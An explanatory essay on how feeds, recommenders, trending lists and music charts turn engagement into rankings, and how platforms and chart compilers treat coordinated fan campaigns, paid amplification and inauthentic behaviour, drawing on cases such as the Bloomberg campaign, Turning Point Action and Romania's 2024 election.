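# Distinguishing authentic coordinated enthusiasm from manipulation in ranking systems

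## How users' actions become a ranking, and where coordination enters

A ranking system orders items for an audience using a record of what users do. Examples include social media feeds, music and film recommenders, lists of trending topics, music charts and review scores. Engineers call the recorded actions (plays, likes, shares, votes, ratings) engagement signals. The quantity that a system maximises or measures is its ranking objective, or target. A feed's target is usually the predicted chance that a user will react to a post, while a chart's target is popularity over a week.

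People who care how an item ranks sometimes organise to change its position. Fans agree to stream a single on release day, campaigners ask supporters to share a post at noon, and promoters pay people to do either. Platforms, chart compilers and researchers disagree about whether a ranking system can distinguish these efforts and whether it should treat them differently.

A musician's new song might attract 1,000 fans, 1,000 activists who think it helps their cause, and 1,000 people to whom a promoter pays a small fee. If everyone plays or shares the song ten times in a day from their one real account, each group produces 10,000 events. The research survey *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2026) describes an online action by its type, its target (another user whom it affects), its content and its time, none of which includes the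 reason for acting.

### From actions to an order

Ranking a feed takes the most steps. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University compared five social media platforms and found the same three stages in each. The system selects a pool of candidate posts, scores each one for the user, and assembles the final sequence, spacing out posts by the same author and inserting advertisements. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced this process through the source code that X, formerly Twitter, has published. X's pool holds about 1,700 posts, some from accounts the user follows and the rest from accounts the user does not. On Facebook, a lightweight model picks about 500 posts before the main scoring begins, according to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, a public description that the company updated in June 2026.

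In the scoring stage, machine-learning models estimate the probability *p* that this user will like, repost or reply to a post. The system multiplies each probability by a weight *w* and adds up the results:

*S* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + *w*₃*p*₃ + …

X was the first major social media platform to publish such a formula, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* Li and Gao's *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) reproduces the 2023 weights, which included 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. A post with a 2% chance of a reply, a 5% chance of a repost and a 20% chance of a like would score 0.27 + 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.42 on those three actions. In August 2026 X published new weights that cut the reply to 5.0, but the formula still added the weighted probabilities together. Li and Gao point out that the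 weights, unlike the predicted probabilities, are the platform's own judgement of what each reaction is worth.

The 10,000 events affect this sum only indirectly, by changing the predictions about one viewer that it adds up. The inputs Meta lists include the number of comments on a post, the number of interactions it has received and how many of the viewer's friends liked it. Meta's *Explaining ranking* states that an Instagram post to which many people have reacted well will appear higher in a person's feed. The events also become part of the data from which the models learn. If a burst of shares raised the predicted chance of a repost in the example above from 5% to 25%, the score would rise from 0.42 to 0.62 and the post would overtake others. Outsiders cannot work out how large the real shift would be. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where X's live code depends on a model, service,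 label list or setting missing from the release, and the ranking components were among the hardest to inspect.

Film and music recommenders often have no network of friends to draw on, and many rely instead on collaborative filtering, which predicts one person's tastes from other people's activity. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* summarises the logic as a question: "How did users similar to this user engage with posts similar to this post?" Similarity here depends largely on behaviour. Two users are similar if they have engaged with many of the same items, and two items are similar if many of the same users have engaged with them.

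A technique called matrix factorisation can predict users' reactions from records of past engagement alone. It starts with a table that has a row for each user, a column for each video and mostly blank cells. The algorithm searches for a short list of numbers for every user and every video, such that multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results roughly reproduces the filled cells. In the Institute's toy example, a video can be funny, informative or both. A user who likes only funny videos has the numbers (1, 0), and a video with both qualities has (1, 1). The result is 1×1 + 0×1 = 1, which stands for a thumbs up. A user who likes both qualities gets 2, which stands for a heart. The same arithmetic then fills in the blank cells. No one has to specify qualities such as humour in advance, because the algorithm derives the numbers from the pattern of who engaged with what. Matrix factorisation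 is too slow for billions of posts. One common alternative represents users and posts as points in a space of several hundred dimensions, but it also relies on records of users' behaviour.

An organised group can therefore affect recommendations to people who have never heard of it. If most of the 1,000 participants also listen to a particular folk singer, the algorithm will detect that the singer and the new song share an audience and start recommending the song to the singer's other listeners.

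Trending lists usually rank topics by how far activity has risen above its normal level, because ranking by total posts would show much the same topics every day. Formulas differ between platforms, but as a simple example, a hashtag that normally draws 200 posts a day and suddenly draws 10,200 has reached 51 times its usual level. A hashtag that goes from 100,000 to 110,000 has gained just as many posts but risen by only 10%. Sudden bursts are the easiest kind of activity for an organised group to produce. *Multimodal Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Cresci and colleagues, 2026) lists using identical hashtags to dominate trending topics as one way users coordinate.

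A chart compiler adds up a week's sales and plays and publishes one list for everybody, without making predictions about individuals. Under the Official Charts Company's *Rules for Chart Eligibility* (2020), which governed the UK singles chart, one sale equalled 100 streams by paying subscribers or 600 streams on free services that carry advertising. So 10,000 plays counted as 100 sales if they came from subscribers, or about 17 if they came from free listeners, assuming the compiler accepted every play. That is very little on a national chart, since the Official Charts Company's *Who are the Official Charts?* puts the weekly total at more than 3.5 billion streams. Larger fan groups can have more effect, and the rules could increase that effect for older songs. Once a song had spent nine weeks on the chart and its streams had declined for three weeks running, each play counted for half as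 much. If the song was still in the top 100 and less than three years old, its plays returned to full value when its streams rose by 25 percentage points more than the market's. A successful push by fans could therefore raise both the number of plays and the value of each one.

The weights in a chart are also a matter of judgement. Billboard, which compiles the main US charts, used to count a subscription stream as three free ones and now counts it as 2.5, according to Music Business Worldwide's *On-demand streams to count more under Billboard's new method*. YouTube argued that "every play should count equally" and stopped supplying data to the US charts after 16 January 2026. The dispute is about how much each person's listening should count, which more listening data would not settle.

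### The assumption of independence

In all four systems, an action serves as evidence of what one person wants, and the designers assume that the person acted for their own reasons. Feed designers rely on this evidence because they cannot observe enjoyment directly. The Knight First Amendment Institute knew of no platform that asks users after every item whether they liked it; companies use likes, comments and reshares instead. The UK chart rules put the designers' assumption in writing by requiring "a genuine transaction by a genuine consumer". The chart code of ARIA (2026), the Australian recording industry's trade body, describes its charts as ranking "the popularity of recorded music in Australia".

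Collaborative filtering relies on correlations between people's choices, so it can't require those choices to be completely independent. It assumes only that, after accounting for shared taste and what each person happened to see, one person's decision to press play adds information to another's. Two jazz listeners who each try a new record and like it therefore provide more information than two people who agreed beforehand to play it ten times, whose plays amount to something closer to one opinion.

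Survey statisticians have a standard way to express the loss. If *n* people each make a decision, and any two of the decisions have a correlation of *ρ*, the group carries about as much information about the wider population as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent people would. For 1,000 people with no correlation the answer is 1,000. A correlation of 0.01 brings it down to about 91, and a correlation of 0.1 to about 10. If everybody simply follows one instruction, *ρ* is 1 and so is the answer. Repetition widens the gap between the record and the evidence, since 10,000 events come from only 1,000 people, and the tenth play from someone who had promised ten adds nothing.

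The error can be large because engagement is normally rare. The Knight First Amendment Institute reports that on most platforms, users engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them. At that rate, an ordinary post needs more than 100,000 showings to get 1,000 reactions. A group of 1,000 people who all arrive through a link in a chat can produce that many in 1,000 showings. Unless engineers correct for how those people arrived, the system's estimate of the post's appeal to other users will be about a hundred times too high.

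Some evidence suggests that coordinated accounts also carry posts further than other accounts do. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (Cinelli, Cresci and colleagues, 2022) examined retweets during the 2019 UK general election. Coordinated accounts retweeted sooner, were closer to the original post in the chain of sharing and drew in slightly more users. But the researchers classed accounts as coordinated when they retweeted unusually similar sets of posts, so the category may include keen party supporters who had never been in contact with each other.

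Users' choices often depend on each other in ordinary life. Friends recommend songs to each other, and people play whatever is already at the top of the chart. Mannocci and colleagues quote a definition of coordination as a "surprising lack of independence". Applying it requires deciding how much agreement would be unsurprising, and they find in their survey that researchers still have no well-defined statistical baseline for this.

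A lack of independence doesn't show that anybody is insincere. The 1,000 fans do like the song, though their plays overstate how much other people will like it, and perhaps how often the fans would have played it without a campaign. The activists want people to hear the song, but don't necessarily want to listen to it themselves. The paid participants may not care about it at all. Yet the fans' plays can be just as correlated as the paid participants' plays.

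### Coordination, inauthenticity and harm

Coordination, inauthenticity and harm can occur separately, but people often confuse them when arguing about manipulation. Coordination means that several people or accounts act together towards a shared aim. Inauthenticity is deception about who is acting, on whose behalf, or how many people are involved. Harm is the resulting damage, online or elsewhere. Cinelli and colleagues call the three "distinct and orthogonal". The table below draws on their examples and on those of Mannocci and colleagues.

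| Coordinated | Deceptive | Harmful | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | Fans who openly organise to support a singer |
| Yes | No | Yes | A hate group whose members organise openly |
| Yes | Yes | No | Arab Spring protesters who hid their identities from the authorities |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | A state disinformation campaign that uses fake personas |
| No | Yes | Yes | One ill-intentioned person with one fake account |

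The last row is easy to overlook. A restaurant owner who praises the restaurant under an invented name deceives readers without coordinating with anyone, so a search for groups of similar accounts would miss the deception.

Harm is often the hardest property to agree on. In January 2021, small investors on Reddit joined forces against hedge funds that had bet that GameStop's share price would fall. The price surged and the funds lost heavily. Observers would disagree about whether those losses were harm or justice.

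Deception does not require fake accounts either. In June 2020 many teenagers organised on TikTok to reserve tickets for a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa, Oklahoma, and later cancelled. The rally's organisers expected a much larger crowd than they got. Facebook's head of security said the company would not have acted against the campaign as coordinated inauthentic behaviour, its term for organised deception that depends on fake accounts.

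Paid campaigns can also fall into different categories while producing the same 10,000 events. People who take a fee to share a song and say so deceive nobody. If they hide the promoter's role and pose as ordinary admirers, they are astroturfing, which means presenting a sponsored or centrally directed campaign as spontaneous public support.

### The hard case

Automated accounts (bots) and fake accounts are easier to judge in principle. If one person runs 1,000 accounts, a count of 1,000 listeners is false, and few people would object to correcting it. IFPI (2026), which represents the recording industry worldwide, announced principles in July that aim partly to keep tracks with fraudulently boosted stream counts out of official charts. Bots and fake accounts can be very hard to find, and even removing all of them would leave most of the problem of distinguishing enthusiasm from manipulation,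 because coordination does not depend on automation. Cinelli and colleagues cite studies that found little or no correlation between the two.

The hard case is when 1,000 real people deliberately act together. Every account belongs to a separate person and every play took place, so the count is accurate, but people disagree about how it should affect the ranking.

People have proposed four ways to treat coordinated support in rankings. Many platforms would count an organised push unless someone misleads others about who is acting, for whom or in what numbers. Critics of organised demand would discount it even when it is sincere, because they think it makes the ranking a worse guide to what the wider audience wants. Defenders of collective action see coordination as a legitimate way for users to help decide what a system shows. Supporters of bridging would combine votes differently, so that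 an item rises when people who usually disagree approve of it.

The four disagree about whether behavioural records can distinguish sincere coordination from staged coordination, whether the alternative counting rules still work once groups organise to exploit them, and how well a ranking target captures what people want.

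## The view that deception separates manipulation from enthusiasm

Most large platforms deal with organised support by looking for deception. On this view, 1,000 people who push a song together are manipulating the ranking only if they deceive somebody. The approach grew out of the 2016 US election, when revelations of Russian interference led to public and regulatory pressure on social media companies to write new policies against covert campaigns, according to François and douek's *The Accidental Origins, Underappreciated Limits, and Enduring Promises of Platform Transparency Reporting*. Facebook called these campaigns coordinated inauthentic behaviour (CIB), a term that Gleicher (2018), then its head of cybersecurity policy, explained in a video.

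### The case for judging deception

A rule against deception lets a platform stay neutral between opinions. Gleicher argued in *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (October 2019) that most of what manipulation campaigns post isn't provably false and would be acceptable political speech if real supporters posted it. Moderators who judged only the posts would either miss most campaigns or silence honest people who say the same things. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) describes a Polish network whose operators ran left-wing and right-wing personas at once and posted as each in groups that shared its supposed politics. Investigators could show that the personas were invented without deciding which had the better arguments. Jakub Kalenský, writing for Disinfo Portal, notes that this approach also helps companies dismiss the charge that they act as a "Ministry of Truth".

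The neutrality applies more to what people say than to who they are. Gleicher's 2019 policy called for the broadest removals against operations by governments and foreign actors, so the same set of fake accounts could bring a heavier penalty if its owner lived abroad.

In principle, a rule against deception does not penalise honest organisers. *How TikTok counters deceptive behaviour* (Pegum, 2024) states that people who genuinely work together to raise awareness, campaign for a cause or express a shared political view do not break TikTok's rules. Political campaigns need that assurance because they constantly ask supporters to post together. The communication researcher Shannon McGregor, quoted in Columbia Journalism Review, calls this "a routine campaign practice".

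Investigators can also prove deception. They can't tell from a play whether the listener enjoyed the song, but they can show that forty accounts log in from one device. Pegum lists shared devices, concealed locations and invented personas among the evidence that TikTok's teams look for. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes operators in Israel, probably working for several clients, who used clusters of automated accounts to comment on posts from the accounts they wanted to promote. AI wrote comments to suit each post, and the operators called the method "Mother-Child". Meta removed 215 Facebook accounts and 1,044 Instagram accounts. Comments feed into the ranking, so a few operators could otherwise have passed for a large, active audience.

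Every covert network in that report used generative AI in some form, yet Meta found them through behavioural signals, technical traces and links between accounts. This is some evidence that investigators can still prove deception when the content becomes more convincing. But the evidence covers only the networks Meta caught, and the company cannot count the ones it missed.

### How Meta's definition narrowed

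Facebook's early definition was broad. When the company removed two Russian operations in January 2019, Gleicher (2019), in *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior from Russia*, described networks of accounts that misled others "about who they were and what they were doing". In October 2019 Facebook gave inauthentic behaviour a separate section in its rules. That text, preserved in the change log of Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* policy, banned using Facebook or Instagram accounts, pages, groups or events to mislead people about several things, including "the popularity of Facebook or Instagram content or assets". The ban applied even if the accounts were real, whereas the more serious offence of coordinated inauthentic behaviour (CIB) required fake accounts to be central to the operation.

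A fan club could conceivably have broken the 2019 rule using only real accounts. If 1,000 people each shared a song ten times to make it look like a spontaneous hit, they arguably misled others about its popularity. The text included no guidance on whether unusual effort by real admirers counts as misleading.

By January 2021, Facebook's *December 2020 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2021) defined CIB as coordinated efforts "to manipulate public debate for a strategic goal", which moved the term further from fandom and commercial promotion. A later revision limited most of the wider policy to inauthentic assets ("assets" is Meta's word for accounts, pages and groups). It described inauthentic behaviour as deception by "a network of inauthentic assets controlled by the same individual or individuals", which no longer fitted real fans with one account each. The revision still listed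 an offence of inauthentic engagement, in which a connected network delivers large quantities of fake engagement to deceive people about how popular something is.

The current version also drops popularity. Meta now bans using inauthentic assets to deceive people about the identity or origin of an audience or of the entity behind the assets, to evade enforcement, or to misuse its reporting tools. Meta probably made this change in December 2025. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), updated on 11 December, announced a rewrite that would help uninvolved communities stay online when a covert operation had targeted or co-opted them. That provision entered the policy in the same revision that removed popularity.

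Fans who use their own accounts now fall outside the rule because the accounts are genuine and because no one person or team controls them. A fan club's organisers may tell members what to do, but they don't have the members' passwords. *Towards a New Typology for ‘Coordinated Inauthentic Behaviour’* (Bruns, 2024) summarises a conference talk in which the researcher Richard Rogers asked whether the narrowing lets Facebook keep dubious coordinated content that no longer meets the definition. One example was the Daily Wire, a US publisher that runs multiple Facebook pages pushing the same content without obvious adversarial intent.

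Meta's *Inauthentic behaviour* standard for advertisers still refers to deception about popularity. For other users, Meta's *Spam* policy partly covers such deception. It bans buying, selling or exchanging likes, shares, views, follows or the use of specific hashtags. It also bans posting or engaging at very high frequencies, whether manually or automatically.

The spam policy depends only partly on deception. A promoter who pays 1,000 people to like a song's video breaks the policy even if everyone is open about the payment. The promoter may, however, pay them to post about the song if they clearly label the posts as branded content. Unpaid fans break the policy only if they share so fast that they reach the frequency limit, which applies whether or not they are sincere.

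Meta can also push a post down the ranking without removing it. In its guidance as of November 2024, Meta said it would reduce the distribution of posts from people who artificially boost views or engagement, including through coordinated sharing of the same content at high rates. It did so partly because it wanted each feed to be "representative of the whole community", and not only of people who share excessively, which has little to do with deception. In April 2025 it announced that it would also rank posts and comments lower for fake engagement, as Tubefilter (2025) reported. By demoting heavy sharers because they are unrepresentative, Meta has already accepted part of the argument for discounting organised demand, even if it classes the measure as one about authenticity.

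### A streaming drive under different rules

X's *Authenticity* policy (April 2025) protects organised fans in one clause but may forbid what they do in another. It allows people to coordinate "authentically" to express "ideas, viewpoints, support, or opposition towards a cause", as long as they break no other rule. But it bans, as engagement spam, "coordinating with and/or compensating others to conduct account metric inflation", and the metrics include likes, replies, reposts and views. It also bans agreements to exchange engagement, such as promising to like other people's posts if they like yours.

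Suppose a fan club's organisers message 1,000 members on the night of a release. They ask everyone to stream the song, to post on X about what they like in it, and to like and repost the singer's announcement until it reaches a target. The streams take place on another service, so X's metrics don't include them. The posts look like permitted support for a cause, if a song counts as one, but the likes and reposts look like coordinated inflation. The same people do all of this in one evening, from their own accounts and without deceiving anyone.

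The outcome depends on what "inflation" means, and X does not define it. If a like from somebody who really likes the song can never be inflation, the clause adds little to X's bans on fake accounts and paid engagement. If it can be, X is punishing the coordination itself, and deception is no longer the policy's only test.

The table applies the current rules of Meta and X, and the TikTok rules that Pegum described in December 2024, to four requests that organisers might make.

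| Request | Meta | X | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post about the song in your own words | Allowed | Allowed, if a song counts as a cause | Allowed |
| Like and share one post to raise its numbers | Allowed, unless the pace is very high | Banned, if this counts as inflation | Unclear |
| Share the post to enter a draw for a cash prize | Banned | Banned, if this counts as inflation | Unclear |
| Use ten accounts that pose as ten fans | Banned | Banned | Banned |

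The three companies agree about invented fans and about people who post their own opinions. They differ on the requests that fall between these, as most streaming drives do. TikTok bans manipulating engagement signals to extend a post's reach, and also bans "instructions on how to artificially increase engagement". Whether a fan club's guide to liking and sharing breaks that rule depends on how TikTok interprets "artificially".

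YouTube's rules on fake engagement target automated views, views from people who never chose to watch, and content that exists only to reward people for engaging. A fan who deliberately plays a video fifty times fits none of these descriptions well. Reddit has long been stricter about votes, and its guidance has treated joining a group that votes together as manipulation even if nobody uses a false account. Reddit's reasoning is closer to the assumption that votes are independent than to a concern about lying.

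### Real people with hidden sponsors

In September 2020 the Washington Post reported that teenagers in the Phoenix area, some of them minors, were earning money by posting comments in support of Donald Trump. Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, funded the work through a marketing firm called Rally Forge. The teenagers took their messages from a shared online document and received bonuses if their activity drew more engagement, according to a follow-up Post article in the Anchorage Daily News (2020). KVIA's *Twitter and Facebook shut down accounts* reports that the operation had escaped disruption because its participants used their own accounts and did not disclose whom they worked for.

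Turning Point Action called the effort "sincere political activism conducted by real people". Many of the posters may well have believed what they wrote. But Facebook's investigators found fake accounts, some with AI-generated faces and others under slight variations of the posters' real names. In October the company removed 200 accounts, 55 pages and 76 Instagram accounts, and banned Rally Forge permanently. It did not penalise Turning Point, because it could not determine how much the group's leaders knew. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Analysis of an October 2020 Facebook Takedown* found that the vast majority of the content was "fairly standard political and issue-based advocacy work", but that the operation used fake accounts extensively.

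Facebook's decision depended on the fake accounts. If every teenager had used only one real account, readers would still have mistaken paid comments for spontaneous opinion, but Facebook's definition of CIB would not have applied. Gleicher told the Post that the company had to base enforcement on "evidence we can observe on the platform", and called on regulators to set clearer standards for what counts as deception in politics. Payments and instructions usually travel through bank transfers and private messages, which a platform can't see, so deception is harder to prove when operators hire real people than when they invent fake ones.

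Michael Bloomberg's campaign for the Democratic presidential nomination tested this point in February 2020. It was hiring more than 500 people at $2,500 a month to text their friends and post on social media from their personal accounts, often using wording the campaign supplied. Four of the five organisers who spoke to the Los Angeles Times for *‘Please disregard, vote for Bernie’* (2020) said they took the job mainly for the money. One of them, a supporter of Bernie Sanders, sent a friend the campaign's praise of Bloomberg and then asked the friend to ignore it. The job's terms required organisers to identify themselves on the accounts they used, but many had not. The campaign compared the project to knocking on doors, and its spokeswoman said that it "was not intended to mislead anyone".

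Twitter suspended 70 accounts. One of the rules it cited barred people from coordinating with others or paying them to produce artificial amplification, "even if the people involved use only one account" (UPI, 2020). Facebook, by contrast, recommended that campaign workers disclose their employer but said it would not remove the posts of those who didn't, because regulators had given no clear guidance (Axios, *Facebook weighs in on Bloomberg's social media tactics*, 2020). It also said it could not assume a financial relationship just because somebody mentioned a candidate (Abril, *Facebook takes issue with Michael Bloomberg's stealthy campaign posts*, 2020). According to Columbia Journalism Review, Facebook did not treat the campaign as CIB, a term it reserved for people who pretend to be someone else.

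Each company made mistakes that the other avoided. Twitter acted against hidden payment, but the Los Angeles Times thought Twitter might also have suspended volunteers and unpaid supporters. This error is predictable, because people who copy a campaign's wording for free post the same tweets as people paid to copy it. Facebook spared the volunteers but left undisclosed paid posts in place.

Covert operators have since made more use of real people. In its 2025 report, Meta described freelance social media managers in Africa who used their genuine accounts to run pages for clients who were probably based in Russia. In one case it removed 67 Facebook accounts and 70 pages, which about 621,400 accounts followed. The freelancers worked separately but ran the same or slightly altered advertisements, often within two days of each other. In most cases Meta had no evidence that they knew of the Russian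 backing. It removed them for trying to avoid its checks on political advertising and for using fake accounts to return after earlier removals. Meta would not have had those grounds if they had declared their advertisements and accepted their first bans. It expects influence operations to rely more on paid intermediaries as its detection of fake accounts improves.

This problem arose in Romania's 2024 presidential election. Călin Georgescu, a far-right outsider, won the first round on 24 November after his videos spread widely on TikTok. Intelligence documents that the president declassified in early December described networks of coordinated accounts and a campaign that paid influencers to describe an ideal president without naming a candidate. Commenters then named Georgescu. The Constitutional Court annulled the election on 6 December. The investigative outlet Snoop later reported that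 tax officials had traced the money for the influencer campaign to the National Liberal Party, which had its own candidate. If so, real people with real followers took one party's money and helped a rival, and it isn't clear who deceived whom.

TikTok's public account of its work in Romania dealt mainly with fake activity. Pegum reported that in Romania the company had blocked nearly 45 million fake likes and more than 27 million fake follow requests since September, and had disrupted three covert networks during the year. These figures don't measure payments to genuine influencers.

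On 17 December 2024 the European Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. The Commission's concerns included coordinated manipulation of TikTok's recommender system and the company's policies on political advertising and paid political content. Article 34 of the Act requires very large platforms to assess risks, including those to elections and public debate, and to consider how "inauthentic use or automated exploitation" of their services affects those risks. Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks they find.

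The Act does not define inauthentic use. Its recitals, the explanatory passages that precede the articles, give fake accounts, bots and "deceptive use of a service" as examples. The last example is broad enough to include a hidden sponsor. These duties fall on the platform, so users do not violate them merely by coordinating. The Commission could in principle fault a platform for how its ranking responds to a campaign without proving that any particular participant lied.

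### Matters of degree

The legal scholar evelyn douek made a more basic objection in her Slate essay *What is coordinated inauthentic behavior on social media?* (2020). "Coordination and authenticity are not binary states but matters of degree", she wrote, in a passage that the Berkman Klein Center's *What Does “Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior” Actually Mean?* quotes. She thought very little online content is wholly authentic, because almost everybody who posts tries to some extent to game the algorithms. Deciding what counts as inauthentic is a value judgement, and she predicted that all kinds of actors would exploit the ambiguity.

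In the song example, the differences are gradual. A friend might recommend the song, a fan account might suggest a time to stream it, and a club might give each member a daily quota and check screenshots. Coordination increases at each step, but no step marks the point where enthusiasm ends. Motives vary just as gradually. One person shares the song out of love for it, another hopes the singer will notice, another has received a free ticket, and another a fee. Rogers's research on behaviour supports the objection. He found that influence operations and major media organisations can leave the same patterns of activity on Facebook.

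Facebook replied that its definition of CIB requires fake accounts that mislead users. In a May 2021 report discussed by the Columbia Journalism Review, the company gave one reason for relying on this test rather than on content, which is that real people sometimes unknowingly post memes made by influence operators. For less serious cases, it uses a range of penalties. In *Inauthentic Behavior Report*, Gleicher (2020) acknowledged "gray areas" between acceptable and deceptive behaviour, and listed warnings and reduced distribution alongside removal.

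This is a reasonable answer to the charge of vagueness, because investigators can establish whether an account's owner exists more reliably than they can measure how authentic a crowd is. But the company gained that clarity by narrowing the category. Bloomberg's organisers and a Turning Point teenager with a single account both hid something readers would have wanted to know, yet neither would have met the definition. The case of the African freelancers suggests that douek's prediction was sound, since their clients recruited the kind of people a rule about fake accounts is least likely to catch.

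Twitter's rule on paid and coordinated amplification took the other approach. It covered more of the hidden sponsorship, but it relied on the word "artificial", and douek considered the meaning of that word a matter of judgement.

### From deception to harm

In September 2021 Facebook began to act against some groups of real people who had not hidden who they were. Gleicher (2021), in *Removing New Types of Harmful Networks*, introduced a policy on "coordinated social harm", meaning campaigns by mostly authentic users who organise to break Facebook's rules systematically and cause harm on or off the platform. He argued that a tightly organised group that repeatedly posts and amplifies prohibited material can do far more damage than any single post, and that deleting the posts one at a time does little to stop it. Under the policy, Facebook could disable the group's core accounts, pages and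 groups, or reduce their reach.

The first target was a network in Germany run by people associated with the Querdenken movement. Querdenken opposed the government's COVID-19 restrictions, and the network promoted the theory that the restrictions were part of a plan to take away citizens' basic rights. Its members used real and duplicate accounts. Facebook said they had repeatedly posted health misinformation, hate speech and incitement to violence, and cited public reports of physical attacks on journalists, police and medical workers. Facebook removed the network and blocked links to its websites, but did not ban all Querdenken content.

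The Nation Thailand's *Facebook announces new policy against coordinated social harm* (2021) described the policy as going beyond the company's long-standing reliance on inauthenticity as the main sign of forbidden behaviour. The policy covered organised abuse that a test for deception would have missed, including "brigading", in which a group floods another account with hostile comments or complaints. According to ABS-CBN News, David Agranovich, Facebook's director of threat disruption, told a press briefing that the company had to be careful to distinguish such networks from people who "organically come together to organize for social change".

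That distinction requires judgements that a deception test avoids. An investigator can establish that two accounts belong to one person without holding a view about lockdowns. To conclude that a network spreads harmful health misinformation, the investigator must decide which health claims are false and which falsehoods are dangerous. Linking a network to violence in the streets also means deciding how far its members are responsible for what others in the movement do. Gleicher's policy limited this discretion by requiring repeated breaches of published rules, so Facebook could not remove a group merely for being unpopular or effective. But Facebook wrote those rules and judged whether people had broken them.

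German legal criticism focused on this power. Verfassungsblog's *Facebook suspends accounts of German Covid-19-deniers* (2021) accepted that the accounts were spreading misinformation, but objected that the removals had no legal basis apart from Facebook's own Community Standards. It described the removals as an example of double standards in debates about content moderation. The policy would also be little use to a chart compiler or a music recommender. Fans who stream a song all day break no rule on hate speech or health, and finding that they have harmed nobody does not determine how much their plays should count.

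## The view that organised demand distorts a ranking even when sincere

Fans who stream a song all day from their own accounts may deceive nobody, but many chart compilers would still count only some of their streams, out of concern for the people who read the chart. A radio programmer who has never heard of the singer treats a number-one single as evidence that very many people like the song. If a small, devoted group put it there by streaming it repeatedly, the programmer's conclusion is false even if the group was sincere.

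Organised demand also hurts other musicians, because a song can only climb a chart if others fall. According to the country music site Whiskey Riff, the industry has used chart positions to decide festival line-ups, record deals and late-night television bookings. A singer with 100,000 casual listeners may miss out on these opportunities because 10,000 organised fans pushed another singer higher.

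This argument depends on what readers think the chart measures, not on whether the campaign is secret. Even if a fan club publishes its streaming targets, a person who looks only at the chart will still misread it. The Official Charts Company calls its UK charts a measure of "what is popular in music right now". Most people probably take that to mean that many listeners like a high-ranking song, although the company doesn't promise to count listeners.

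A fairly small group of people can produce a large number of plays. The average song in the UK Top 40 had 1.7 million streams a week in 2022, by the company's figures. About 24,000 people could match that by each playing a song ten times a day, if the compiler counted every play.

### The position a record would "otherwise achieve"

The Official Charts Company's UK singles rules of January 2020 forbid record companies, artists and any "other party" from acting in a way that is designed to distort the chart or has "the effect of distorting" it. Distortion means getting a record a higher or lower position "than it would otherwise achieve". Because the effect alone is enough, a sincere fan club could break the rule without intending to distort the chart.

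The company's album rules of January 2023 share the singles rules' general aim of reflecting popularity accurately, based on genuine transactions. In New Zealand, Recorded Music NZ's *Chart Rules* (2025) repeat the distortion clause almost word for word. Under these rules, it may also be a breach to cause people to buy or stream music in ways that "do not reflect genuine consumer choice".

To apply the clause, a compiler has to estimate how many plays a song would have had without the campaign. Suppose 1,000 fans would have played a song three times each on their own, but played it ten times each because of a campaign. The campaign added 7,000 of the 10,000 plays, but the compiler's records show only the total. It could compare the song with the singer's previous release, but the new song may have had more plays because it is better.

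The campaign may also have effects that nobody would want to remove. If it lifts the song into the Top 40, some people will hear it on the radio, like it and start playing it themselves. Their plays are genuine, but would not have happened without the campaign. If three rival fan clubs each push a different song in the same week, removing only one campaign's effect produces a chart position that is no more natural than the real one.

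A literal reading of the clause would also prohibit advertising, since a poster is meant to get a record a higher position than it would otherwise reach. Recorded Music NZ partly deals with this by applying its unfair advantage clause to activity "outside recognised industry practice". A label's television campaign therefore counts as normal practice, while a fan club's streaming party may not. This distinction depends on industry custom, so it favours those who established the customs.

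Chart compilers even allow for some sudden collective surges. In New Zealand, singles and albums leave the main charts 18 months after they first appear, but they may return for up to 13 weeks because of a viral moment or a meme. ARIA, the Australian trade body, has a similar rule for albums that have been out of its top 100 for at least ten years. A meme can start with one teenager or with a fan club's planning group, and the resulting streams look much the same.

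The chart's formula also helps determine the position a record would "otherwise" reach. Chart Watch UK's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the example of Olivia Dean's "Man I Need", which had enough streams to be number one for the first three months of 2026. A UK rule that halves the value of an older song's streams kept it from holding the top position for those months. The 2020 rules also allowed a lead artist no more than three singles in the Top 100, so a fourth song could not chart however many people played it. Such rules have reasonable purposes, such as making room for new music, but they leave a compiler with no untouched order of popularity to restore.

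### Counting customers instead of copies

In practice, compilers restrict particular kinds of transaction and rarely try to calculate the missing position. ARIA's code of August 2026 gives the example of a fan who buys four vinyl copies of the same edition of an album at a record shop. The shop reports one customer and four sales, and ARIA counts one sale. For downloads, ARIA asks online shops how many different customers bought each product and uses that number.

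ARIA's code counts identical physical records bought in a single transaction as one sale. This brings the chart closer to a count of people, but one person can still count more than once. A fan could buy another copy the next day, or buy four different editions. ARIA sets no limit on how many eligible variants of an album it will add together. Its definition of an eligible stream doesn't include a limit per listener either, so 400 plays by the same fan can all count.

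ARIA also rejects sales and streaming reports from artists, fan clubs and their websites unless the supplier can show that it is independent or submits to regular outside audits. The rule concerns who keeps the records, so fan club members' purchases from an ordinary shop still count.

Another of ARIA's rules is closer to the main argument because it treats purchases as real but unrepresentative. ARIA receives physical sales from a sample of shops and scales up the album figures to estimate the national total. If a singer signs records in one of those shops, scaling up that day's sales would imply similar crowds at other shops. Record companies and retailers therefore have to report such events at least five days in advance, and ARIA counts the resulting sales without scaling them up.

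ARIA treats unexplained bursts more harshly. If nobody can adequately explain an abnormal pattern of sales or streams, ARIA removes it, or discards the supplier's entire file for the week if it cannot separate the abnormal data from the rest. In its frequently asked questions, ARIA warns independent musicians that it may remove unusual sales if nobody told it about the activity behind them. This could exclude purchases by sincere fans whose plans the record company didn't know about. A label that fills in the form can keep its spike, though its customers may be no more sincere than those fans.

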